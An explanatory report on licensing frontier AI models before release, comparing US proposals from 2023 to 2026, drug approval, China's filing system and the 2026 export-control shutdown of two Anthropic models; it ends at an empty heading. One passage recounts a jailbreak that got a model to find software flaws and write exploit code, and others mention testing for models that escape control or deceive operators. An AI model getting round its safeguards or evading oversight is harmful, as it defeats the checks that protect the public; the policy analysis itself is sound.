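# Pre-deployment licensing of frontier AI models under gradual and discontinuous capability gains

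## What it means to license an AI model

A pre-deployment licence is permission that a developer must get from a public authority before it can lawfully release an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Licensing proposals usually cover only frontier models, which *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Licensing has been part of American debate since 2023, when Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included it in their framework for an AI law. Its supporters often argue by comparison with medicines, aircraft and nuclear power. These comparisons are useful up to a point, but AI models are unusual things to license because of how companies make them and what happens to them afterwards.

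### From training to release

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large web of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights, and training is the process of finding good values for them. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other material, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples, reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't. They alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

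All that spending produces the model's weights, which *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for American approval rules, describes as a single computer file. Anyone with a copy of the file is in much the same position as the company that trained the model, and copies spread easily. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMa model in February 2023, and that users had posted them on several websites within a week.

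A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. The ones that matter most for licensing test whether it could do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. The score depends partly on the tester, because the same weights perform better with a well-chosen prompt, with tools such as a search engine, or with a little extra training. Testers call drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation", and poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Even careful tests have limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world.

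Companies can start using their models internally well before release, and sometimes they never release them. Anderljung and colleagues note that a firm could keep a model to itself and sell what the model helps it invent. Outsiders know very little about models during this internal deployment, and a rule that applies only at release doesn't cover it. A licensing law therefore has to specify the licensed step, the act that needs permission: training, internal use or release.

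A company can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send requests to the model. The company can then filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Alternatively, it can publish the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and users can more easily remove its safeguards and can run it without monitoring.

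Models also change after release. Developers update them, customers fine-tune them on their own data, and users discover better ways to prompt them. One well-known early technique was to ask a model to reason step by step, which significantly improved its performance. An authority could therefore approve a model in March and find that it is noticeably more capable by September, even though no one broke the rules.

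### The default

A licence differs from other rules in that it prohibits an activity by default. Biber and Ruhl (2016), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, define a permit as an agency's permission to do something that a statute would otherwise prohibit, where the agency has discretion to refuse and a court can review its decision. They place permits on a spectrum from "prohibited until permitted" to "permitted until prohibited". At the first end, officials review each application, and the activity may not begin until they approve it. At the other, the agency approves a whole category of activity in advance and intervenes only when it sees a reason to. A pre-deployment licence in the full sense sits at the "prohibited until permitted" end.

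A scheme's name is a poor guide to whether it is a licensing scheme. The US Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, counts registrations, certificates and charters as licences, among many other things. Biber and Ruhl treat anything with all the elements of their definition as a permit, whatever the statute calls it. Whether federal oversight of AI models amounts to licensing is currently disputed in the United States, where a June 2026 executive order set up voluntary sharing of models with federal evaluators. By the Hoover Institution's account, the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, but the Cato Institute argues that the government may have created an approval system in practice.

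Most AI licensing proposals require testing as well as permission. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, reserve the term "approval regulation" for a regime in which the firm must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. (The FDA is the US Food and Drug Administration.) They argue that the tests and the veto strengthen each other. The regulator probably sets a higher bar than the firm would set for itself, so the firm tests more. Most of the regime's cost, they say, comes from these tests rather than from the official decision.

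Officials also need a standard for making licensing decisions. It can be a broad principle, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, or a specific rule that names the evaluation a developer must run. Schuett and colleagues find that specific rules are easier to enforce but go out of date quickly. They recommend relying mostly on principles, under close oversight, in the early years of frontier regulation.

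### One model under eight rules

Suppose a company has finished a model, Heron, and plans to sell access to it from 1 March. Heron can give a novice real help in making a dangerous pathogen. A determined tester could find this out, but the company has not looked hard enough to know.

| Rule in force | What the company must do before 1 March | What happens if the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|
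| Liability | Take reasonable care | Heron goes on sale; courts deal with any harm later |
| Recall power | Nothing | Heron goes on sale and stays there |
| Audit | Often nothing; the auditor may come later | Heron goes on sale |
| Registration | File facts about Heron with a government registry | Heron goes on sale once the filing is complete |
| Notification | Tell the authority its plans | Heron goes on sale |
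| Mandatory testing, no veto | Run set tests and report the results | Heron goes on sale, whatever the results |
| Licence with a deadline | Apply, then wait out the review period | Heron goes on sale when the period ends |
| Full licence | Apply, then wait for a decision | Heron stays off the market |

Liability leaves the decision with the company and relies on the prospect of paying for harm to encourage care. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was mostly a liability bill. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), it would have required developers to submit safety plans and let the state's attorney general seek damages if a failure to take reasonable care led to mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Its trigger, the test that decides which models or developers a law covers, was the amount of computation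 used in training. Heron's maker would have had to write a plan and would have had good reason to test harder, but it would not have needed permission.

Registration looks more like a licence, since selling an unregistered model may be illegal, but a developer only has to file to get it. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) sets out a scheme in which a developer would disclose a model's size, its training data, the tests it has run and the risks it knows of, without having to meet any standard or pass any test. Heron would get its registration even though its form would omit the pathogen problem, which the company never found. The scheme would also make commercial buyers check a model's registration, so that officials could halt a model quickly by suspending its registration, for example after a rival developer disclosed a danger that others had not yet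 tested for. Officials would still have to learn of the danger first and then act on it.

A notification requirement can gradually become a licensing requirement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how this could happen for training runs. Companies would first give notice of a planned run, later submit a risk assessment with the notice, and eventually might have to wait for approval, as rocket launch operators already do.

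Mandatory testing without a veto gives officials information, but they must find some other way to act on it. Carpenter and Ezell cite the US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, which made developers report certain test results to the government. Under a rule like that, officials might well learn before 1 March what Heron can do, but the rule would give them no power to stop the sale. An audit checks whether a system complies with regulations, standards or best practices. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), a law review article that compares the common proposals, classifies audits as a measure that need not happen before a product reaches the market.

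A recall happens only after a product has been released. In 1937 an American company shipped a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. It contained a deadly solvent. *Certified Safe* recounts that the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect the bottles, and that more than 100 people had died by the time they recovered the last of them. Heron runs on its developer's own servers, so a recall could be much faster. If the developer had published the weights, it could not retrieve the copies people had downloaded.

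In 1938 Congress responded to the deaths with a deadline-type licence, under which an application to sell a new drug took effect automatically unless officials objected. In 1962 Congress began requiring the FDA's affirmative approval, a change the U.S. Supreme Court explained in a 1973 case about citrus-extract capsules. The US Code's *New drugs* (2016) section bars anyone from putting a new drug into interstate commerce without an approval in effect.

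The difference is large for Heron because officials who are short of staff, or who can't tell what a test result means, will often do nothing. The model can then be released once a deadline passes, but under a full licence it stays unreleased, whether or not it is harmless.

### Licensing a model, a developer or a use

So far, the requirement for permission has applied to Heron itself. A legislature could instead license the company, much as banks in the European Union need authorisation to operate and can lose it. Heron's maker would have to satisfy the authority that its security and testing procedures were adequate, and accept inspections, but it could then release Heron and its successors without separate approval for each. Alternatively, the law could license uses. Heron could then be sold freely, but a firm that built it into a diagnostic device would need approval for the device.

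Ball and Ramakrishnan want frontier AI regulation, whether or not it involves licensing, to cover large developers instead of particular models. Much of their case is that training computation is a poor trigger for regulation. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below SB 1047's computation threshold. They add that a system's abilities increasingly come from the software around the model and the computing power used to run it, which a rule based on training doesn't account for.

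These are good reasons to let a company's size or spending decide who falls under the law, but weaker reasons to give up decisions on individual models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan do leave room for some requirements based on a model's properties. A developer licence alone doesn't require any official to examine Heron itself, and a company with an excellent record can still train a model that surprises it. A use licence has a different gap, because it covers the maker of the diagnostic device but misses the novice with the pathogen, who won't apply for a licence.

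Older licensing regimes license different things. Drug approval covers a particular product, and Carpenter and Ezell stress that the regulator governs the molecule even more than the firm. Aircraft certification, as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains, approves a design and, separately, the manufacture of copies to that design. Reactor licensing covers the building and operation of a nuclear plant, for which developers must supply a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable. Unlike an approved molecule, an AI model may change after approval through updates, fine-tuning and new tools, so whoever drafts a model licence must decide how much change requires a new one.

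### What the permission buys

Requiring a licence for release gives the public a chance to have a model examined before it can do harm outside the company, and to refuse release if the examination finds a problem. The value of this check depends on how much people would have learned anyway, from the previous model and from the first months of using this one, and on whether they would have learned it in time. That in turn depends on how capability grows. With gradual gains, each model is only a little more capable than the last, and institutions can notice harm and respond before the next one arrives. With fast continuous gains, capability stays on a predictable curve but outpaces ordinary rule-making. With a capability jump, a model is far more capable than the earlier trend predicted for its date, and experience with its predecessors is a poor guide to what it can do.

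## The licensing proposals and how they differ

Two laws that require a licence can treat the same model very differently, mostly because of five details: what triggers the requirement, which step needs a licence, what standard the model must meet, who tests it, and what happens if the authority does not decide. American legislators have tried several combinations since 2023. They have been fairly specific about testing, but much less specific about the standard or what happens without a decision.

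### The framework of 2023

Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework in September 2023, when they led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The framework is one page long. One paragraph covers licensing, and most of the page covers other subjects, including export controls, deepfakes and children's safety.

The version from the Office of Senator Blumenthal would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a developer would have to register information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would be subject to strong conflict-of-interest rules. State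 attorneys general might share enforcement, and people harmed by a model could also sue.

Read literally, the framework probably would not have let this body keep Heron, the imaginary model with the pathogen problem, off the market. The conditions all concern programmes that a developer keeps running, and the audits cover "companies seeking licenses". The body could presumably turn down a company that had no testing programme. But Heron's maker could run its tests, get an alarming result and release the model anyway, and it would still have met every condition. Officials who wanted to stop the release would have to argue that a company which ignores its own tests is not really managing risk. That is a decent argument, but nothing in the text settles it, and the framework neither gives the body a power to refuse a particular model nor rules one out. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI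 Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, summarises the scheme as a licensing regime for AI developers, which seems right because the scheme is closer to a banking licence than to drug approval.

The framework sets no pass mark for the tests and no deadline for the body. It is also unclear whether the licence is needed for training or only for release. The reference to pre-deployment testing points to release, but the duty to register falls on companies "developing" models, which could include training. The framework gives only an example, GPT-4, of what would trigger the requirement. GPT-4 was at the frontier in September 2023 and is far behind it now, so a statute would have had to choose between a threshold that moves with the frontier and a fixed one that covers more ordinary models every year. A bill has to settle all of these points, which is too much to expect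 of a one-page framework.

### The bill of 2025

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025, would require the Secretary of Energy to set up a testing programme within 90 days of enactment. The programme would cover any system trained using more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). Developers would have to take part and hand over any material the programme needed, which could include the system's code, training data and weights. A developer that failed to do so could not deploy the system, which means giving anyone outside the company access to it, including through sales or open-source release. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of violation.

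The bill is stricter than the framework in several ways. The framework left testing to developers and used audits as a check, whereas the bill assigns testing to a government department. The department's testers would have to try to break a model's safeguards with the skill of sophisticated attackers. They would look for signs that the model could escape human control, deceive its operators, be used as a weapon by a foreign adversary or threaten critical infrastructure. The list of adverse incidents also includes significant erosion of healthy labour markets, which seems hard to test for in a laboratory. A developer that violated the rules for a year would owe at least $365 million, enough to put most start-ups out of business, though the largest developers could pay it.

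Yet the bill would not let the department block a release. Testing would be mandatory, with a heavy penalty for refusal, and the department would then give the developer a formal report on the risks it had found, along with recommended containment measures. The developer could release the model immediately afterward, whatever the report said. Heron's pathogen problem would very likely come to light under this bill, which is a real improvement on the framework, but the department could not act on it. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on catastrophic risks from AI, similarly describes the bill as disclosure before deployment and welcomes it as a foundation for later controls.

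The department decides nothing, so its silence has no legal effect. But the bill does not define what it means to "participate" in the programme, so it is unclear whether a developer complies while the tests are unfinished. A Secretary could keep asking for more material and treat the model as undeployable until it arrived, which would in effect be a veto, although a court might not accept it.

On some points the bill is looser than the framework. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that training GPT-4, the senators' example in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is well below the bill's 2025 threshold. The bill also leaves out high-risk uses such as facial recognition, replaces the independent body with a programme inside a cabinet department, and drops the conflict-of-interest rules. The Secretary could propose a better definition of the systems to cover, but it would take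 effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it, so an outdated threshold could remain in force until Congress acted.

In its commentary, MIRI regrets that the bill requires no disclosure before training begins or before a company uses a system internally. The bill may reach a little further than this suggests. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who has taken steps to start a qualifying training run, and developers must hand over material on request whether or not they plan to release the model. An official could therefore arguably ask for the weights of a powerful unreleased model, but would first have to know that it existed, and the company would have no duty to disclose it.

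The bill leaves licensing for later. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that recommends licensing requirements, standards and certification procedures based on the test results. The Secretary would update the plan every year until the programme expired after seven years. The senators, who had earlier proposed a licence without a standard, now propose tests that might show what the standard should be. This order is sensible if there is time for it, but even on the bill's own schedule a veto would be at least a year away, and Congress would then have to pass another law. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a tracking page, showed no action after the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

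### The bills of 2026

In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 23 July, Obernolte introduced a reworked version as the FRONTIER Act. Its main requirements are model cards (short public accounts of what a model is and can do), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*).

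The July version defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the senators' bill, but it counted any later substantial modification as well as the original run (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). A developer therefore could not stay under the threshold by splitting training into two stages. The bill also imposed heavier duties on larger developers, and the Office of Rep. Obernolte praised it in a statement for tying coverage to substantial spending on AI research and development. The bill was a compromise between the computation threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan criticised and the company-based trigger they preferred.

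Many safety organisations cared less about the trigger than about who would write the standards. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and many others in a letter to the Senate's leaders (ARI, 2026). They cited incidents that summer in which AI models had escaped human oversight, and asked for government, not companies, to set and enforce safety standards. They also wanted mandatory independent evaluation before both internal and external deployment, and freedom for states to go further than Congress.

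By then, the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill of their own, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). They were discussing a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block certain models that it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who should run the tests, and the draft would have overridden state AI laws. A different bill would have created an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to models, but opponents blocked it in September. A 45-day period could be part of a licence with a deadline if the model may go on sale on day 46 without approval, or part of a full licence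 if it may not.

By early December three bills had become the leading proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* and found that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, a large change from the summer drafts.

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, is the only one of the three that is plainly a licensing law. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Independent verification organisations, which are government-approved private bodies that check developers against safety standards, would run the tests. Relying on these tests would spare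 the regulator from hiring hundreds of scarce specialists, but its decisions could be no better than the tests.

The SAFE AI Act takes the opposite approach to testing and would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Its sponsors are the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, making it the only one of the three bills with support from both parties. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026) also promised civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a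 serious and immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues add that officials could limit how fast capabilities grow, and they consider the act the strongest of the three bills.

The bill may be the strongest of the proposals, but it isn't quite a licensing scheme. The announcement does not mention licensing, and the Secretary would have to act to block a release. The bill's binding standards bring it close to licensing, because deploying a model that fails them would be illegal even without an order from the Commerce Department. Much therefore depends on the quality of the standards, since a model that met them but was dangerous in a way their drafters had not anticipated could be deployed unless the Secretary intervened.

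Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act keeps the independent verification organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards. An organisation assessing a developer will therefore have to use some other standard, most obviously the developer's own risk framework, which is what the signatories of the September letter had asked Congress to avoid. The lack of a standard may also weaken the government's power to block models, since a company challenging a blocked release in court could reasonably argue that it had broken no rule. In the bill's favour, it has no fixed standards to revise when the tests improve, which matters because, as Schuett and colleagues point out, specific rules go out of date quickly.

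The difference between a power to block and a duty to get approval is easy to underrate, because both let the government stop a model. It shows most when the evidence is thin. Heron's maker has not looked hard enough to find the pathogen problem, so neither side can prove much. Under MONITOR the company would have to satisfy the regulator, and thin evidence would be a reason to withhold approval. With only a blocking power, officials would have to reach a conclusion, put it in an order and perhaps defend it before a judge, and thin evidence would be a reason to let the model go. (Anthropic circulated a draft of its own in October that Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged much weaker than the July version of FRONTIER.)

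None of these bills is law. Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. At that point the SAFE AI Act was a discussion draft, following an outline on 19 November, and its sponsors were still asking for comments. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan also released a summary of the revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with full text to follow. Obernolte is no longer a formal sponsor of that bill, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

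The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then, including the 2025 bill, will lapse. The sponsors will have to start again, most of them under better conditions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Democrats will still be short of the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, and President Trump could veto whatever passed. The party also had not settled on how to proceed. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, while some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster. Most of the SAFE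 AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, so a law signed in the middle of 2027 would not be fully in force until about the end of 2028.

### Drug approval as a template

The bills leave many practical questions to a future regulator. *Certified Safe* tries to answer them in advance, with a scheme that borrows from the approval of medicines and aircraft. The scheme would cover only the largest AI projects. A developer would need approval before a large training run and again before deploying the finished model, and the model would be monitored after deployment.

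At the second gate, officials can examine the model and ask for experiments that demonstrate its safety. At the first, there is no model yet, so they have to base their decision on the company's plans, its security and a forecast of what the training will produce. The first gate has one large advantage over every American bill so far, because the company has to go to the regulator before it has spent the money for training and before there are any weights to steal.

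*Certified Safe* lists five difficulties. A company might deploy a model without permission. Officials have to specify what makes a model ready for deployment. The experiments have to be reliable. Safe models need a way out of the process before it becomes expensive, and the process must not create too much paperwork. Specifying what makes a model ready seems the hardest to settle in legislation, since none of the four proposals sets the standard itself. The 2023 framework had no pass mark, the 2025 bill put off the question for a year, and FRONTIER has no binding standards. The SAFE AI Act requires standards but leaves the government to write them.

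In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell ask whether drug-style approval transfers to frontier AI at all. They think a simple copy would fit badly and give four main reasons.

AI models are harder to define for licensing than drugs. A drug is a molecule at a given dose for a given disease, whereas an AI model has no fixed purpose and changes after approval. Careful drafting can deal with some of this. The July version of FRONTIER counted substantial modifications towards its threshold, and the 2025 bill treats anyone who substantially modifies a covered system as a developer. But the 2025 rule could catch a small firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model, and it does not specify when a modification becomes substantial.

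A deeper problem is Knightian uncertainty, which economists distinguish from risk because nobody can put a number on the odds. A drug trial measures how often a side effect occurs in a few thousand patients, and a regulator can weigh that rate against the benefit. Nobody has a comparable rate for an AI model that helps to cause a pandemic or escapes its developer's control. A regulator can measure whether Heron helps novices in a test, but estimating the probability of a catastrophe from that result takes a good deal of guesswork. This seems to be the most serious of the four objections, because better drafting won't remove it. Approval could still be useful, because officials could refuse a model for having a dangerous ability without estimating how likely a disaster is, much as they might refuse to let a company sell explosives to strangers.

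Carpenter and Ezell also point out that harm from a model can spread beyond its users. One user may be enough to harm a great many people who have never used the model, whereas most side effects of a drug fall on the person who agreed to take it. Antibiotic resistance is a partial parallel in medicine, since one patient's treatment can make another's less effective, but drug approval was not designed to handle that either. The potential for harm to spread strengthens the case for checking a model before release, but it also makes the checking harder, because a trial on volunteers reveals little about the risk to everyone else.

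Their remaining reason is that responsibility is divided among companies. One may train a model, another host it, a third fine-tune it and a fourth build it into a product. A licence for the first company doesn't cover the others, whose choices may be what leads the model's abilities to cause harm.

Carpenter and Ezell leave licensing open as an option, but they recommend learning from other kinds of AI regulation first, while evaluation methods improve. Drug law took roughly this path. The 1906 federal statute dealt with adulterated and mislabelled medicines and required no approval before sale. The United States took another 56 years to reach full licensing in 1962, and it needed the Elixir Sulfanilamide disaster along the way. Carpenter and Ezell's advice is good if AI licensing can wait even a tenth as long.

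### China's filing system

China already operates a permission system for AI, though for rather different purposes. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, companies must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities if they offer the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most chatbots. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover internal deployment.

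China calls its procedure filing, but it works much more like a licence. Baidu, the search company, had been showing its Ernie Bot to invited users since March 2023, and opened it to everyone on 31 August only after the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had cleared it. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that officials had visited AI companies to question their models in person. An employee of one firm said its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and that the whole process took months. The regulator had nonetheless registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

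Unlike the American bills, the Chinese system has a pass mark. Under a February 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, companies must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. They must test the model on at least 1,000 of these, drawn at random, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. Companies can run the tests themselves or hire someone else to do it.

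Such numbers are possible because nearly all the listed risks concern content, such as political speech the state forbids, discrimination and breaches of privacy, and an examiner can read an answer and mark it right or wrong. It is much harder to judge whether a model could help a novice through months of laboratory work, or would behave differently when nobody was testing it. China's experience is good evidence that a government can make hundreds of AI services wait for permission without halting its industry, but weak evidence that the same officials could recognise a dangerous capability.

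### The proposals side by side

The table compares the schemes on the five points. An entry of "waits" in the last column is correct only if the scheme has no clause that grants approval automatically after a set time. With such a clause, the entry would be "goes ahead".

| Scheme | Trigger | Licensed step | Standard | Who tests | If the authority does not decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | "Sophisticated" general-purpose models; high-risk uses | Unclear; the developer holds the licence | Developer maintains four programmes | Developer, subject to audit | Left open |
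| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | More than 10^26 training operations | Release | Cooperation with testing | Department of Energy | Model goes ahead if the developer has cooperated |
| MONITOR Act (2026) | Advanced models | Release | Regulator's approval | Independent verification organisations | Model waits |
| SAFE AI Act draft (2026) | Frontier models | None as such; testing precedes internal use and release | Binding government standards | Government evaluators inside companies | Model goes ahead if it meets the standards |
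| Revised FRONTIER Act (2026) | Frontier models; more than 10^26 operations in the July version | None as such; government can block a model | No binding federal standard | Independent verification organisations | Model goes ahead |
| *Certified Safe* (2024) | Largest AI projects | Large-scale training, then deployment | Experiments that demonstrate safety | Left to the scheme's detailed rules | Project waits |
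| China's filing system (2023) | Public services that could sway opinion | Offering the service to the public | Mostly rules on content | Company or its contractor, then officials | Service waits |

Among the American bills, MONITOR is the one that makes a developer wait for a decision, but only at release, so a company could use a model like Heron internally for months without asking anyone. The SAFE AI Act sends evaluators in much earlier, before internal use, but relies on its written standards or on the Secretary to stop a dangerous model. If the standards had missed the danger, an evaluator would still have to persuade the Secretary to act.

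## The informal approval system in the United States in 2026

While Congress debated licensing, the Trump administration started deciding when some frontier models could be released to the public. In June 2026 it restricted two Anthropic models so tightly that the company took them offline, and two weeks later it got OpenAI to hold back a third. No AI statute required this, and officials published no criteria for it. These interventions are the main real case of the American government controlling the release of frontier models, but much of what happened is still secret, and the most drastic intervention came after a release.

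### Mythos and the June order

Anthropic imposed the first restriction itself. In April it shared a model called Mythos with a limited group of companies and institutions, and warned that the model was too good at finding security flaws in software to distribute more widely. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that about 200 firms had access by early June through an invitation-only programme called Project Glasswing. The restriction was voluntary and not a form of licensing, since Anthropic could have lifted it without anyone's permission. Mythos alarmed US officials enough that they changed policy, whether or not it also broke the earlier trend in capabilities.

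The White House withdrew a draft executive order on 21 May, and President Trump signed an order on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials.

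Formally, this is far short of a licence. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer one day or none, and the process does not end in an official decision. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* repeats this. The trigger is also narrow, because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. Heron, whose problem involves pathogens, would not be covered unless it also had very strong cyber capabilities.

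But the disclaimer limits only what section 3 authorises. It doesn't stop officials from requiring a licence under another law, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order builds much of what a mandatory regime would need, above all a government benchmark for telling when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Ten days after the signing, well before the benchmark or the framework was due, the Commerce Department turned to another law.

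### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was available to the public with strong safeguards, and redirected some kinds of query, including those on cybersecurity and biology, to an older model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected Glasswing partners for defensive work.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. From then on, it needed an export licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

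According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable identified some software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the exploit, including its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

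If those results are right, the Amazon report was poor evidence that Fable had made attackers more capable. They don't prove that Fable was safe, because somebody might have extended the technique to more dangerous tasks, and Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down. But the government has published no evidence against them. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics about the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence.

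At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, said the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. CAISI's findings are not public. Outsiders have only Anthropic's brief account, which says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with an emergency shutdown, unless CAISI reached it only afterwards or another agency had seen something worse.

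The government had also seen the model before launch. Anthropic says that US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards in the preceding weeks. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The model still lost its permission three days after it went on sale, because of a tip from another company. The public record doesn't show whether the testing missed something important or the government overreacted to something minor, but either would be a problem for a licensing scheme that depends on tests.

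The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners", and exempted named organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 therefore returned first, but only for organisations that defend networks and infrastructure, while Fable stayed offline. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that other agencies had cleared Fable but the Pentagon and the NSA had not. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July.

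By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff and computing power to help test them, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. In his final letter, Lutnick attributed the lifting of the controls to commitments by Anthropic, including one to detect and address security problems proactively, according to DW's account of a Reuters report.

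From 12 June, Anthropic was under a licence requirement in law as well as in substance. It needed permission, officials had discretion to withhold it, and the two models stayed offline unless they acted. The intervention had begun as a recall and become a full licence. In the settlement, Anthropic also promised access to later models. It had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, so this was probably not a great sacrifice, but Anthropic made the promise while its main product was offline, so it was not voluntary in the ordinary sense.

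### Export law as a licensing law

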